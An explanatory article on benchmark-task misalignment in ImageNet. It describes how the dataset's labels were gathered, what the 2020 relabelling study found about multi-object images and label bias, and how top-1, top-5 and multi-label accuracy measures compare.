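# Benchmark-task misalignment: when models score well but disagree with human judgement

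## What is benchmark-task misalignment, and how did ImageNet get its labels?

Benchmark-task misalignment is a systematic difference between what a benchmark rewards and what the people who wanted the task done would judge correct. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) used the term in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, a study of ImageNet, which is a large collection of photographs labelled with object names that researchers use to compare image-recognition systems. They argued that the labels differ from human judgement in regular ways, and that a system can raise its score by learning these differences. According to Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, accuracy on ImageNet is still the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition, and most researchers compute it from the 2012 labels.

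### What a score stands for

A benchmark is a shared test for comparing models. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes the procedure as splitting the data into a training set and a test set, letting model builders use the training set however they like, and ranking their models on the test set. In image classification, each item is a photograph with a label, the recorded name of a class such as "whippet" or "church". Training adjusts the model so that its outputs match the training labels more often. At test time, the model receives photographs that were not in the training set, and a program counts how often its answers match the labels. Nobody looks at the photographs again to check whether the answers were sensible, so the only human judgement in the score comes from the people who recorded the labels.

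People want a system that recognises objects, and the number of labels it matches is useful only as a sign of how well it does that. Tsipras and colleagues call benchmarks "only proxies for real-world tasks".

Benchmark-task misalignment is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things they could not observe directly, such as personality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models in *Measuring what Matters*. They treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the recorded answer. They reviewed 445 papers on language-model benchmarks and found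 that 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity.

Benchmark-task misalignment occurs when a benchmark's answer key differs from the answers people would accept, even if the task is exactly the one they care about. It is a narrower fault than a lack of construct validity, which can also arise because the designers picked the wrong task. For example, school problems might turn out to be a poor sign of reasoning.

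### Scores that are too low and scores that are too high

Misalignment makes a score too low when the benchmark counts a valid answer as wrong, and too high when it accepts an answer that people would not give.

One ImageNet photograph is labelled "pier", but when Volkov and colleagues relabelled it they recorded a suspension bridge and a cliff, and no pier. A model that correctly answers "suspension bridge" therefore loses a point, while one that wrongly answers "pier" gains one. Because the first error lowers accuracy and the second raises it, an overall accuracy of 85% does not show how much either error affected the score, and two models with the same accuracy may have been affected differently.

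This can happen even when the recorded label is correct. Another photograph in the same relabelling shows a desk. Its original label, the single class recorded for it in the 2012 dataset, is "computer mouse", and the photograph does include a mouse. But the annotators also found a keyboard, a space bar, a mobile phone, the desk itself, a window shade, a T-shirt and a sweatshirt, all of them ImageNet classes. Misalignment can come from a label error, where people reject the label for an image, or from a label bias, where several labels are acceptable but the way the data were collected regularly favoured one of them.

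### Why random mistakes do less harm

Any large dataset contains slips, and slips alone are not misalignment. Suppose that chance has replaced each label, with probability *e*, by one of the other *K* − 1 classes, without regard to the picture. Take a model that names the true class a fraction *a* of the time. Its expected score is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*) × *e* / (*K* − 1).

The first term counts correct answers where the label is also correct. The second counts wrong answers that happen to match a wrong label. With 1,000 classes and 6% of labels scrambled, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 84.6%, and the second term contributes less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Every model loses practically the same share of its score, so the better model still ranks higher, and the scrambled labels contain no pattern for a model to learn. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent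 Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a more general theoretical proof that noisy labels do not prevent a reliable ranking of models. The same work also showed that when annotators are unreliable, collecting only one label per item is best for ranking.

When labelling mistakes follow a pattern, a benchmark can give its lowest score to the model an expert would rank highest. Volkov and colleagues traced one ImageNet picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist based in Utah. The snake is a sidewinder, an American species that looks nearly identical to the viper to non-experts. In an invented example, 60 of 100 test photographs of sidewinders are labelled "Saharan horned viper", and the training set has the same mixture. A model that identifies the snake correctly every time scores 40, while a model that always answers "Saharan horned viper" scores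 60. If the 60 mislabelled pictures also share some visible trait, such as a watermark from one website, a model that has learned to use that trait can score 100 while naming the wrong snake 60 times.

Statisticians classify label noise by what it depends on. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) gives the usual categories. Noise is "completely at random" if the chance of a mistake depends on neither the item nor its class, "at random" if it depends only on the class, and "not at random" if it also depends on features of the item. The formula above describes noise completely at random, while the watermark case is an example of noise not at random. The noise in real benchmarks seems to be far from the harmless, completely random kind. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had people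 check suspect labels in ten widely used datasets, including ImageNet, and concluded that the errors were primarily systematic. They give the example that a tiger in ImageNet is more likely to be mislabeled "cheetah" than "CD player".

### How ImageNet's builders chose and found the pictures

"ImageNet" can mean either a large image database or the subset of it used in a yearly contest. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) built the database at Princeton and described it in *ImageNet*. By 2014 it had grown to more than 14 million images. The contest began in 2010 and used a subset of 1,000 classes. Practitioners who say "ImageNet" usually mean the 2012 contest data for image classification, according to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), gives the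 size of that dataset as 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so researchers commonly use the validation images as their test set, and later studies relabelled those images.

The classes come from WordNet, a database of English that groups words with the same meaning into sets ("car" and "automobile" share one) and arranges the sets in a tree, with "chair" below "furniture". The organisers chose 1,000 sets such that none lies above another in the tree, so "dog" and "whippet" can't both be classes. For 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, bringing the number of breeds to 120. Because no class lies above another, the classes are distinct as concepts, but a single photo can still show objects from more than one, such as a mouse and a keyboard on the same desk.

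For each class, the builders queried several image search engines with the WordNet synonyms. Search engines return only a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so the builders made more queries by adding words that appeared both in the class's WordNet definition and in a set higher up the same branch of the tree. For example, WordNet defines a whippet as a "small slender dog of greyhound type developed in England", so they searched for "whippet", "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They also translated the queries into languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had on average more than 10,000 candidates per class. They needed that many because they wanted 500 to 1,000 clean pictures for each class, and only about 10% of image search results were accurate at the time.

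By this point each image already had a label, which was the search term that had returned it. Tsipras and colleagues call this the proposed label. An image returned for "whippet" could enter the dataset as a whippet or be left out, but no later step could relabel it as an Italian greyhound. Much of their argument rests on how little the remaining step could change the proposed label.

### The question put to the workers

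The remaining step was human verification. The builders hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About 49,000 people from 167 countries took part over several years, according to *Datasets*. Each worker saw the definition of one class, a link to its Wikipedia page and a grid of candidate pictures, and selected every picture containing an object of that class. Because the builders wanted variety, the instructions encouraged workers to select pictures regardless of clutter, partly hidden objects or the number of objects shown. Tsipras and colleagues call this the CONTAINS task, in which the worker judges whether one given class appears in an image without seeing any alternative classes.

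Several workers judged each picture, and harder classes needed more votes. For every class, the builders first had at least ten workers vote on a sample of images, then used those votes to calculate how confident they could be in a label given the votes for and against it. Two votes in favour and none against gave 97% confidence that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% that it showed a Burmese cat, because workers often disagreed about that class. Workers kept voting on each remaining picture until the confidence passed a set threshold.

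Voting of this kind removes some errors and leaves others alone. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement, and write the label that a worker gives as the true label plus an error with three parts:

error = *β* (difficulty of the item) + *ρ* (lasting tendencies of the worker) + *σ* (passing circumstances, such as fatigue).

Adding voters reduces *ρ* and *σ*, as long as these differ between voters. It doesn't change *β*, because a picture that misleads one non-expert tends to mislead others in the same way. If most people mistake a sidewinder for a horned viper, collecting ten votes instead of two makes the wrong label look more certain.

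### What this design let through

The workers evidently did well at rejecting obvious errors, such as a handbag among the results for whippets, since about nine in ten search results were wrong to begin with. Similar classes were harder. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and Tsipras and colleagues observe that non-experts can't be expected to tell them all apart. The workers also didn't know which other breeds were on the list, so they didn't know how fine a distinction they had to make. A worker shown the wrong terrier under a plausible name would probably accept it, and the search engine's mistake would become the label.

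ImageNet's builders did test their labels and found few errors. Deng and colleagues had an independent group verify the pictures in 80 classes, drawn at random from different depths of the tree, and reported an average precision of 99.7%. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images of the contest set by hand and found 5 errors, the same rate. Volkov and colleagues, by contrast, reject about 12% of the original labels in the validation set. Differences between the test and validation images cannot explain the gap, since the organisers had divided one pool at random into the two sets. Some of it may come from class definitions, which the 2026 team revised, but much of it probably comes from the question the checkers were answering. The early checkers started from the recorded label and judged whether it was correct, which is close to what the workers had already done. The 2026 annotators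 studied groups of related classes side by side before they labelled anything.

Pictures with several objects raise a separate problem, even when workers make no mistakes. Workers were told to disregard clutter, so they could accept a street scene as a picture of a car wheel, a traffic light or a minibus, depending on which search query had found it. Volkov and colleagues conclude that the query typically determined the label, and that the labelled object is often not the dominant one in the picture.

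Russakovsky and colleagues knew that using one label per image was a compromise, which they made to limit costs. When they later prepared a smaller set for a different task, they calculated that checking 60,000 images for each of 200 classes would take 80 times the effort of confirming one class in each of 150,000 images. By the same arithmetic, asking a yes-or-no question about every class for each classification image would have taken 1,000 times the effort of the single question they asked.

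### Top-1 and top-5 accuracy

The contest organisers also saw that single labels would make scoring unfair. In their example, an image labelled "strawberry" contains both a strawberry and an apple, and nothing in the image shows which one a model should name. They therefore let each model return five answers per image and counted the image as correct if any of the five matched the label.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's most confident answer matches the original label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which any of its five most confident answers matches. In the early contests the organisers also computed a measure that gave a smaller penalty for confusing two breeds of dog than for confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the competing systems in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers used only top-5.

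The four spare answers deal with the strawberry and the apple, but top-5 tends to inflate accuracy on single-object images, as Tsipras and colleagues note. If a photograph shows only one dog, a model can list four wrong breeds ahead of the right one and still receive full credit. Spare answers also don't help when the label itself is wrong. For the bridge labelled "pier", a model still has to list "pier". Top-1 accuracy, the figure that researchers now report most often, avoids the inflation but brings back the original unfairness, since "apple" is counted as wrong.

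## What did Tsipras and colleagues find in 2020?

The workers who checked ImageNet's labels judged one proposed label at a time. Tsipras and colleagues wanted to know what people would answer if they could compare several labels, so they relabelled 10,000 of the 50,000 validation images, drawing ten at random from each class. They found that more than a fifth of the images show objects from several classes, and that people often accepted another label as readily as the original one. They also found that people accepted the best models' answers almost as often as the original labels.

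### How they collected the new labels

According to VentureBeat's *MIT researchers find systematic shortcomings in ImageNet data set*, the researchers thought the ideal dataset would have pictures of single objects, each labelled by experts with its exact category, but would be expensive and hard to scale. The team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk instead, as ImageNet's builders had. Untrained workers can't choose from 1,000 classes, so each picture needed a short list of plausible labels.

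The team built the first version of that list from the predictions of ten classifiers trained on ImageNet, ranging from AlexNet (56.5% top-1 accuracy) to EfficientNet-B7 (84.6%). For each image, they collected every model's five most confident predictions and added the original label. The predictions often overlapped, so this produced about 14 potential labels per image, out of a possible 51.

The team then repeated the CONTAINS task for every potential label, using grids of 48 images. Nine workers judged each grid, for 20 cents each. At least five images in every grid were controls, which were validation images that already had the label being tested. The team discarded all the work of ten people who repeatedly missed most of the controls, and any other grid on which a worker had ticked fewer than 40% of the controls. They threw out 3,617 of 35,406 completed grids.

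This gave them a selection frequency for each image-label pair, the fraction of annotators who said that the class was present. If seven of nine workers tick a picture for "whippet", the selection frequency is 7/9, or 0.78. The team always kept the original label, along with every other label that had a selection frequency of at least 0.5. They also kept labels with lower frequencies if they were far from the original in WordNet, because these probably named a different object. They added labels to very short lists and usually cut long ones to six.

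The team left about 3,100 images out of the CLASSIFY task because the original label had more than twice the selection frequency of any other candidate label. It also excluded 150 images in which no worker had seen the labelled object. For each of the remaining 6,761 images, workers saw all the candidate labels together. They selected one label for each distinct object and one label for the main object. If they couldn't decide between two breeds for the same dog, they had to pick the more likely one. But they could select both "car" and "car wheel", because the instructions treated a part as a separate object.

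Nine workers labelled each image in this round too, and each worker earned 8 cents per image. At these rates, wages for labelling a fifth of the validation set come to about $12,000 across the two rounds. The team published the answers from both tasks as MadryLab's *Fine-grained annotations for the ImageNet validation set*.

### How they turned the answers into objects

Two workers can give different names to the same object. In an example from Tsipras and colleagues, a photograph shows a soccer ball and a terrier. One worker selects "soccer ball" and "Scotch terrier", and another selects "soccer ball" and "toy terrier". Together they have used three labels for two objects.

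To work out which labels belong together, the team relied on the instruction to give one label per object. If a worker selected two labels, that worker must have meant two different objects. If no worker selected both "Scotch terrier" and "toy terrier", these may be competing names for one dog. A program tried every possible grouping and chose the one that best avoided joining labels that workers had used for separate objects. With two objects, there are three ways to group the labels in the example:

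| Grouping | Conflict with the workers' answers |
|---|---|
| soccer ball / Scotch terrier or toy terrier | none |
| soccer ball or Scotch terrier / toy terrier | one worker treated the ball and the Scotch terrier as separate |
| soccer ball or toy terrier / Scotch terrier | one worker treated the ball and the toy terrier as separate |

The program therefore treats the two terrier labels as names for one dog and gives the dog whichever name more workers chose. Majority vote determined how many objects an image contains. An image's main label is the one most annotators chose for its main object.

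### Pictures with several objects

By this count, 2,156 of the 10,000 images contain objects from at least two ImageNet classes. Many of the combinations recur, such as suits with ties and space bars with keyboards. Pairs this regular come from the choice of classes rather than from random clutter.

The number of multi-object images depends partly on what counts as an object. A photograph of a single racing car is included because "car wheel" is also a class. But a separate team, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), arrived at a similar figure in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Three labellers who had studied the class distinctions in detail reviewed the answers of 72 models on 20,000 validation images. They found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the images, although they also accepted synonyms and gave labels the benefit of the doubt when a picture was unclear.

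In 650 of the 2,156 images with several objects, or 30%, most annotators chose a main object other than the one named by the original label. This often happened with the class "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet. The helmet is distinctive, but people tended to choose the soldier's "military uniform" as the main object. Models still predicted the original label on such images much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random, which suggests that they use cues people do not.

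Across all the images, the workers' main label matched the original label only about 80% of the time, even though the original was always on their list. The 650 images can explain at most about half of these mismatches. In the rest, workers saw one object and gave it a different label from the original. Some of these mismatches were probably the workers' mistakes. Tsipras and colleagues found that people confused similar classes more often than models did, especially dog breeds.

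### Other labels with as many votes

Repeating the CONTAINS task also let Tsipras and colleagues test how well ImageNet's original checking procedure could have worked. ImageNet's builders had asked workers about one label per image, whereas the 2020 study asked the same question about roughly 14, with separate groups of workers judging different labels. For nearly 40% of the images, workers selected another label at least as often as the original one. For more than 70%, they selected another label at least half as often as the original.

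One photograph, for example, looks like a monastery, but its original label is "church". Another seems to show a missile, but its original label is "projectile". Both labels are plausible until one learns that "monastery" and "missile" are also ImageNet classes.

The 40% figure is not an error rate, because workers should accept both labels when, for example, a desk holds a mouse and a keyboard. But images with several objects can't account for all of these cases. Even if all 2,156 of them were included, more than 1,500 single-object images would remain. The team found single-object images for which workers had accepted as many as ten classes. The votes can't determine which of those labels is correct, so the label comes from the search query. Label bias can therefore affect single-object images too.

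Tsipras and colleagues attributed part of the confusion to the question itself, because workers selected far fewer labels in the CLASSIFY task. Some of that drop follows from the rules, since nine workers who each name one main object can give at least two votes to no more than four labels, while the CONTAINS task has no such limit. The comparison shows that people can select many labels when answering yes-or-no questions but only a few when choosing directly, though it doesn't prove that they recognised the objects any better when they saw the alternatives.

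The team also found images that were probably just mislabelled. Besides the 150 in which no worker saw the labelled object, another 119 had an original label that nobody chose in the CLASSIFY task. Together they make up 2.7% of the sample, far below the roughly 12% that Volkov and colleagues later found in the whole validation set. Crowd workers can't detect errors that require expert knowledge. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that an expert examined the validation images labelled "black-footed ferret" and found that only one showed that species, while 80% showed domestic ferrets.

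### Class pairs that models couldn't tell apart

For some pairs of classes, workers consistently accepted both names for images of either class, yet models distinguished some of these pairs well. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the search engines had returned pictures for the two names that were different enough for models to tell apart. If so, the labels contained information that the workers had not supplied and could not check.

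On other pairs, even the best models were less than 40% accurate. They mostly erred by choosing the other class in the pair, and no model distinguished the two classes much better than chance. Accuracy on these pairs barely improved from the weakest models to the strongest, although overall accuracy rose by 28 percentage points over the same range.

"Rifle" and "assault rifle" were one such pair, so close in meaning that workers could easily accept the wrong one. In other cases, the builders' instructions added to the confusion. The classes "maillot" and "maillot, tank suit" share a name, and the builders gave workers overlapping Wikipedia links for "laptop" and "notebook" computers.

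Kisel and colleagues later traced some of these overlaps to the dictionary definitions. WordNet defines one maillot as tights for dancers or gymnasts and the other as a woman's one-piece bathing suit, so the two classes should be easy to separate. It defines a "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but ImageNet's pictures for that class show ordinary sunglasses, as do those for the class "sunglasses". For laptops and notebooks, even the definitions overlap. The team also tested OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to written class names and wasn't trained on ImageNet's labels. It classified 35.8% of the training images labelled "laptop" as laptops and 44.6% as notebooks.

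Tsipras and colleagues think the poor results probably arose because the search engines mixed up the pictures for the two names and the workers failed to sort them out. It seems unlikely that laptops are just hard to recognise, given that the same models could distinguish many breeds of dog. If the pictures in two equally large classes are a random mixture, even a model that has learned all it can will get only half of them right. It could do better only by fitting accidental features of the test images, so the team asked whether higher accuracy on these classes would be an improvement.

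### How several objects affect accuracy

Top-1 accuracy was about ten percentage points lower on multi-object images than on the rest, for weak and strong models alike. The team then measured multi-label accuracy, which counts a model's first choice as correct if it matches any label that people accept for an object in the image. By this measure, models did about equally well on images with one object and images with several, so most of the ten-point drop came from marking valid answers wrong.

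Multi-object images make up 21.6% of the sample, so a loss of ten points on them lowers a model's overall accuracy by about two points. That is more than the gap between some neighbouring models in the study, such as EfficientNet-B5, B6 and B7, which have top-1 accuracies of 83.8%, 84.1% and 84.6%. If the loss were the same for every model, it would not change their order, but a two-point penalty for valid answers makes gaps of half a point hard to interpret.

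The contest organisers had introduced top-5 accuracy to avoid this penalty. To test whether it did, the team looked at "top-5 corrections", images where a model's first answer doesn't match the original label but one of its next four does. If top-5 scoring mainly helped with crowded pictures, most corrections would involve two different objects, like the strawberry and the apple. For the more recent models, only about 20% did.

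EfficientNet-B7's top-5 accuracy is 97.0%, 12.4 points above its top-1 accuracy. If a fifth of the difference comes from images with several objects, that accounts for about 2.5 points, close to the two-point penalty that top-5 scoring was meant to remove. The other ten points come mostly from additional guesses about the same object. Some of those guesses deserve credit, since answering "notebook" for a laptop is not a real mistake, but many are ordinary errors. Across the 72 models that Shankar and colleagues studied, top-5 accuracy was a median of 7.4 points higher than multi-label accuracy.

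### People accepted most of the models' answers

Tsipras and colleagues used the same annotations to judge models without relying on the original labels. They measured how often workers said that a model's predicted class was present in the image (the prediction's selection frequency) and how often the prediction matched the main label. Models with higher top-1 accuracy did better on both measures, and the improvement was larger than their additional matches with the original labels could explain.

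A simple formula shows what that means. Let *a* be a model's top-1 accuracy, *s* the average selection frequency of its answers that match the original label, and *m* the average for its answers that don't. The average selection frequency of all its answers is

*a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *m*.

Suppose that *s* is 0.9 and *m* is 0.4. Raising accuracy from 60% to 80% increases the average from 0.70 to 0.80, even if the model's wrong answers are as bad as before. If *m* also rises to 0.6, the average reaches 0.84. The team found an extra gain of this sort, because people found a larger share of the better models' mistakes reasonable. For every model, workers accepted a large share of the answers that ImageNet's scoring counts as wrong.

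Workers were almost as likely to say that the object predicted by the best models was present, or was the main object, as they were for the labelled object. The averages were close partly because these models' predictions usually match the labels. If a model matches the original label on 85% of images, the two can differ only on the remaining 15%. If workers accepted the original label 80% of the time on those images and the model's answer only 60% of the time, the overall averages would still differ by only three percentage points.

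Looking only at the images where the model and the label disagree is more informative. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) used a separate set of human labels to judge these disagreements, leaving out any image for which people accepted both answers or neither. For early models, people mostly accepted the original label over the model's prediction, but for the best models by 2020, they accepted the prediction more often. This harder test supports the reassuring part of Tsipras and colleagues' findings.

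To find where the remaining confusions came from, the MIT team sorted the 1,000 classes into 11 broad groups, such as dogs, vehicles and clothes, and recorded how often people and models gave an answer from the wrong group. Both often confused groups with little in common, usually ones whose objects appear together in photographs. A model that seems to mistake a piece of clothing for a device may have named another object in the picture. As models became more accurate, their pattern of errors grew more like that of the human annotators.

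### Why human approval was also a problem

If people can't distinguish a model's answers from the original labels, they can't judge whether the next model is better. Suppose a new model gains a point of accuracy by matching more of the labels on pictures of terriers. It may have learned to recognise the breeds, or it may have learned an accidental pattern in the pictures that search engines returned for each breed's name. A worker who doesn't know the breeds would probably accept the answers in both cases. Tsipras and colleagues concluded that crowd workers might no longer be able to separate real progress from a closer fit to ImageNet's quirks.

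They also did not conclude that the remaining errors were unimportant. For many images, the original label may be right and the workers may lack the knowledge to confirm it. Shankar and colleagues, for example, consider ImageNet's dog labels high quality because they come from descriptions on the photo-sharing site Flickr, which the dog's owner often wrote. A model that learns these labels may learn something true that most annotators don't know, and the model would be marked wrong for it when compared with the main label. If workers choose between two breeds at random, even a model that always names the right breed will agree with them only by chance.

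The study's human measures therefore work well for blatant mistakes but much less well for fine distinctions between animals, where the strongest models may already have been better than the people judging them. The better models made fewer blatant mistakes, such as naming an object that isn't in the picture.

### Limits of the study and the team's replies

Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they also used untrained annotators, who make mistakes, and that some pictures are ambiguous without more context. They argue that the new labels are still good enough to reveal the dataset's systematic faults. This is convincing for images with several objects, because seeing a tie and a suit in the same photograph takes no expertise, and the annotators tended to agree on how many objects an image contained. It is less convincing for the main label of a picture with a single animal, because nine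 people can share the same misconception.

The study could also have missed objects because it used models to propose labels. If none of the ten models ranked an object among its top five answers, the workers never had the chance to select it. All ten had trained on ImageNet, so they might neglect the same objects. The team reduced this risk by choosing models of very different accuracy and always including the original label. Beyer and colleagues, who also used models to suggest labels, tested how much such a method misses. Five computer-vision experts labelled 256 images, and a chosen set of six models proposed 97.1% of the labels the experts settled on. The 2020 MIT study used other models and a different rule, so the figure doesn't carry over exactly. Any omissions would make its count of multi-object images too low. Volkov and colleagues later put the share of images with several labels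 at 33.3%.

A less obvious bias arises because ImageNet's images had already passed a vote. The team's five members, with one other researcher, had just described this effect in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), a study of an attempt to recreate ImageNet's test set. They explain it with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. After ten flips each, a few of the fair coins will also have landed heads every time. The flips alone can't distinguish them from the rigged coins, so the best estimate of how often a coin lands heads depends on which pile it came from.

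The same reasoning applies to votes on images. If *s* is the true selection frequency of a label and *ŝ* is the frequency measured with a few workers, then

*p*(*s* | *ŝ*) is proportional to *p*(*s*) × *p*(*ŝ* | *s*),

where *p*(*s*) describes how common each true frequency is among images of that kind. Original labels have already survived one vote, so most have a high true frequency. If only four of nine workers select one, the low result is more likely to be bad luck than it would be for an unfiltered label. The rival labels had not passed such a vote, and many of them don't fit the picture, so an unusually high result for one of them is more likely to be too high. Both effects would exaggerate how often a rival matches the original label.

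Tsipras and colleagues responded by repeating the analysis with five of the nine workers, since having fewer voters makes the measurements noisier and should increase the bias. The results changed little, and for more than 70% of images workers still selected another label at least half as often as the original. The team also noted that most of their findings rest on the CLASSIFY task, which doesn't have this bias. These include the multi-object counts and the main labels, but not the 40% figure, which comes directly from the CONTAINS votes.

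That figure may also depend on how the researchers ran the task. Using 40 workers per image, Engstrom and colleagues measured an average selection frequency of 85.2% for original ImageNet labels, while an earlier team had reported 71% with the same interface. Engstrom's team had screened its workers and changed the mix of pictures in each grid. Selection frequency therefore depends on the setup as well as the picture, and the share of images with a strong rival label would probably change under different conditions.

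The team studied only validation images, reasoning that the training images would have the same systematic faults because the builders had used the same procedure for both. This is plausible for the dataset as a whole but can be wrong for individual classes. Kisel and colleagues report that the builders collected the validation and test images up to three years after the training images. The class "canoe" consists mainly of canoes in the training set, with some kayaks and other boats, but every picture of it in the validation set shows a kayak.

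## How is agreement between models and people measured?

Several measures compare a model's predictions with people's answers. They can produce different results for the same predictions because each uses a different kind of human answer. Some use votes on the predicted label, a single best label, or a list of acceptable labels. Others use the full range of answers people gave, or the mistakes they made.

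In the formulas below, *N* is the number of images, *f*(*x*) is the model's first choice for image *x*, and Σ sums over all the images. *I*(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Top-1 accuracy is (1/*N*) Σ *I*(*f*(*x*) = *y*(*x*)), where *y*(*x*) is the original label.

### Votes for the model's answer

The selection frequency of the prediction, which Tsipras and colleagues used to judge models, is

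(1/*N*) Σ *s*(*x*, *f*(*x*)),

where *s*(*x*, *c*) is the fraction of annotators who say that class *c* is present in image *x*. Suppose a model labels three images, and nine, six and none of nine workers accept its answers. Its score is (1 + 0.67 + 0)/3, or 0.56.

This measure gives credit for naming any object in the picture, and partial credit for a doubtful answer. A model that mistakes a dog for a similar breed usually loses less credit than one that mistakes it for a lorry, whereas top-1 accuracy penalises both mistakes equally. But because the votes come from the CONTAINS task, a model that calls a monastery a church may get nearly full credit.

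The votes also cover only the labels that workers judged. If a newer model chooses a label they didn't judge, researchers have to collect more votes before they can score that answer.

### Matching the main label

Accuracy against the main label is

(1/*N*) Σ *I*(*f*(*x*) = *m*(*x*)),

where *m*(*x*) is the label that most annotators chose for the main object. It penalises a model that predicts the original label when people think another object is more important, so it can expose a model that has learned ImageNet's habits.

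Scoring a model against the label people chose most often is a strict test, because a label that wins by one vote counts as much as a unanimous choice, and a model gets no credit for naming the second of two equally prominent objects. The score also reflects only non-experts' judgement of what is correct.

A model scored against the most common human answer loses points when it is right and that answer is wrong. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, gave 45 models 80 black silhouettes to identify and compared their answers with those of ten people from an earlier experiment. Claude Sonnet 5 named the correct object 82.5% of the time but gave the most common human answer only 71.3% of the time. The 11.2-point difference is the share of silhouettes on which the model was right and the most common human answer was wrong, minus the share on which both gave the same wrong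 answer.

### Accepting any valid label

Multi-label accuracy replaces the single correct answer with a set of labels, *L*(*x*), that people accept for the image:

(1/*N*) Σ *I*(*f*(*x*) ∈ *L*(*x*)).

The symbol ∈ means "is one of". The measure gives a model full credit even if it names a vase in the corner of a portrait of a cat.

The result depends on how people built the label sets. For ReaL accuracy (short for "reassessed labels"), Beyer and colleagues asked five annotators to judge each proposed label, answering "yes" or "no" if they were 95% sure and "maybe" otherwise. A statistical model then estimated how often each annotator made mistakes and combined their answers. For animals, the team counted the original label as a sixth annotator, because it often drew on expert websites. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team dropped the other 3,163 images because no label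 survived.

The annotators saw only 24,889 of the 50,000 images. For the rest, the team kept the original label without a human check because all the models that proposed labels agreed with it. ReaL accuracy therefore can't reveal mistakes that those models share with the original label.

Beyer and colleagues also considered a stricter test of whether a model's second and third choices are acceptable too. Models did much worse on these than on their first choices. But models with better first choices also had better second and third choices, so the team kept scoring only the first choice by default.

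Shankar and colleagues used a class-averaged version. It calculates accuracy separately for each class and then averages the results:

(1/*K*) Σ (accuracy on the images of class *c*),

where *K* is the number of classes and the sum runs over the classes. The full validation set has 50 images per class, so the class average equals the ordinary average. The two separate once a team drops more images from some classes than from others. If one class keeps 50 images and a model gets 45 right, while another keeps 10 and the model gets 5 right, its ordinary accuracy is 50/60, or 83%, but its class-averaged accuracy is (90% + 50%)/2, or 70%. This stops large classes from hiding failures on small ones, but it makes the score more sensitive to individual images. Here, one more correct answer in the small class would add five percentage points.

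Another version treats synonymous classes as equal. If annotators recorded "laptop" and the model answers "notebook", the ordinary multi-label formula marks it wrong. Volkov and colleagues therefore expand each set:

*L*\*(*x*) = *L*(*x*) plus every class that is equivalent to a label in *L*(*x*).

A prediction is correct if it is in *L*\*(*x*), and images with no valid label don't count. The measure no longer tests whether a model can separate the merged classes, which is reasonable if the classes don't differ.

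Some classes overlap without being equivalent. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) also accept a broader class than the labelled one. "Tusker" means an animal with tusks, so they accept it for an image labelled "African elephant", but not the reverse, because a tusker could be a boar. After allowing for these overlaps, they scored 962 models with the class-averaged measure and found that missing labels explained up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors.

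### One set of predictions, three scores

The table shows five invented images and one model's predictions. A 1 means that the measure counts the prediction as correct.

| Picture | Original label | Main label | Accepted labels | Prediction | Top-1 | Main label | Multi-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A whippet on a lawn | whippet | whippet | whippet | whippet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A lemon on a dining table | lemon | dining table | lemon, dining table | dining table | 0 | 1 | 1 |
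| A man in a suit and bow tie | bow tie | suit | suit, bow tie | bow tie | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A tabby cat beside a vase | tabby | tabby | tabby, vase | vase | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A violin | cello | violin | violin | cello | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | | | **60%** | **40%** | **80%** |

Top-1 accuracy counts the model as correct when it calls a violin a cello, because the original label contains the same mistake. The other two measures don't, but they score the bow tie and the vase differently. The model's score should be 40% if the task is to name the most important object, or 80% if it is to name any object in the picture.

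### Why multi-label accuracy is more lenient

When a team relabels a benchmark, the score of an unchanged model can move in two ways. The model gains a point wherever its prediction differs from the original label but people accept it. It loses a point wherever its prediction matches an original label that people reject. Therefore

multi-label accuracy − top-1 accuracy = share gained − share lost.

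In the table, the model gains 40 points on the lemon and the cat and loses 20 on the violin, so its score rises by 20 points. If annotators add labels but never reject any, no model's score can fall.

Multi-label accuracy is especially lenient on images with several objects. If an image has three accepted labels and a model picks one at random, the model matches the original label only a third of the time, but multi-label accuracy always counts its answer as correct.

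Dropping images can also raise scores, even if no labels change. Suppose a model has 85% top-1 accuracy on all 50,000 validation images but only 50% on the 3,163 that Beyer and colleagues dropped. Its accuracy on the remaining images is 87.4%, which is 2.4 points higher.

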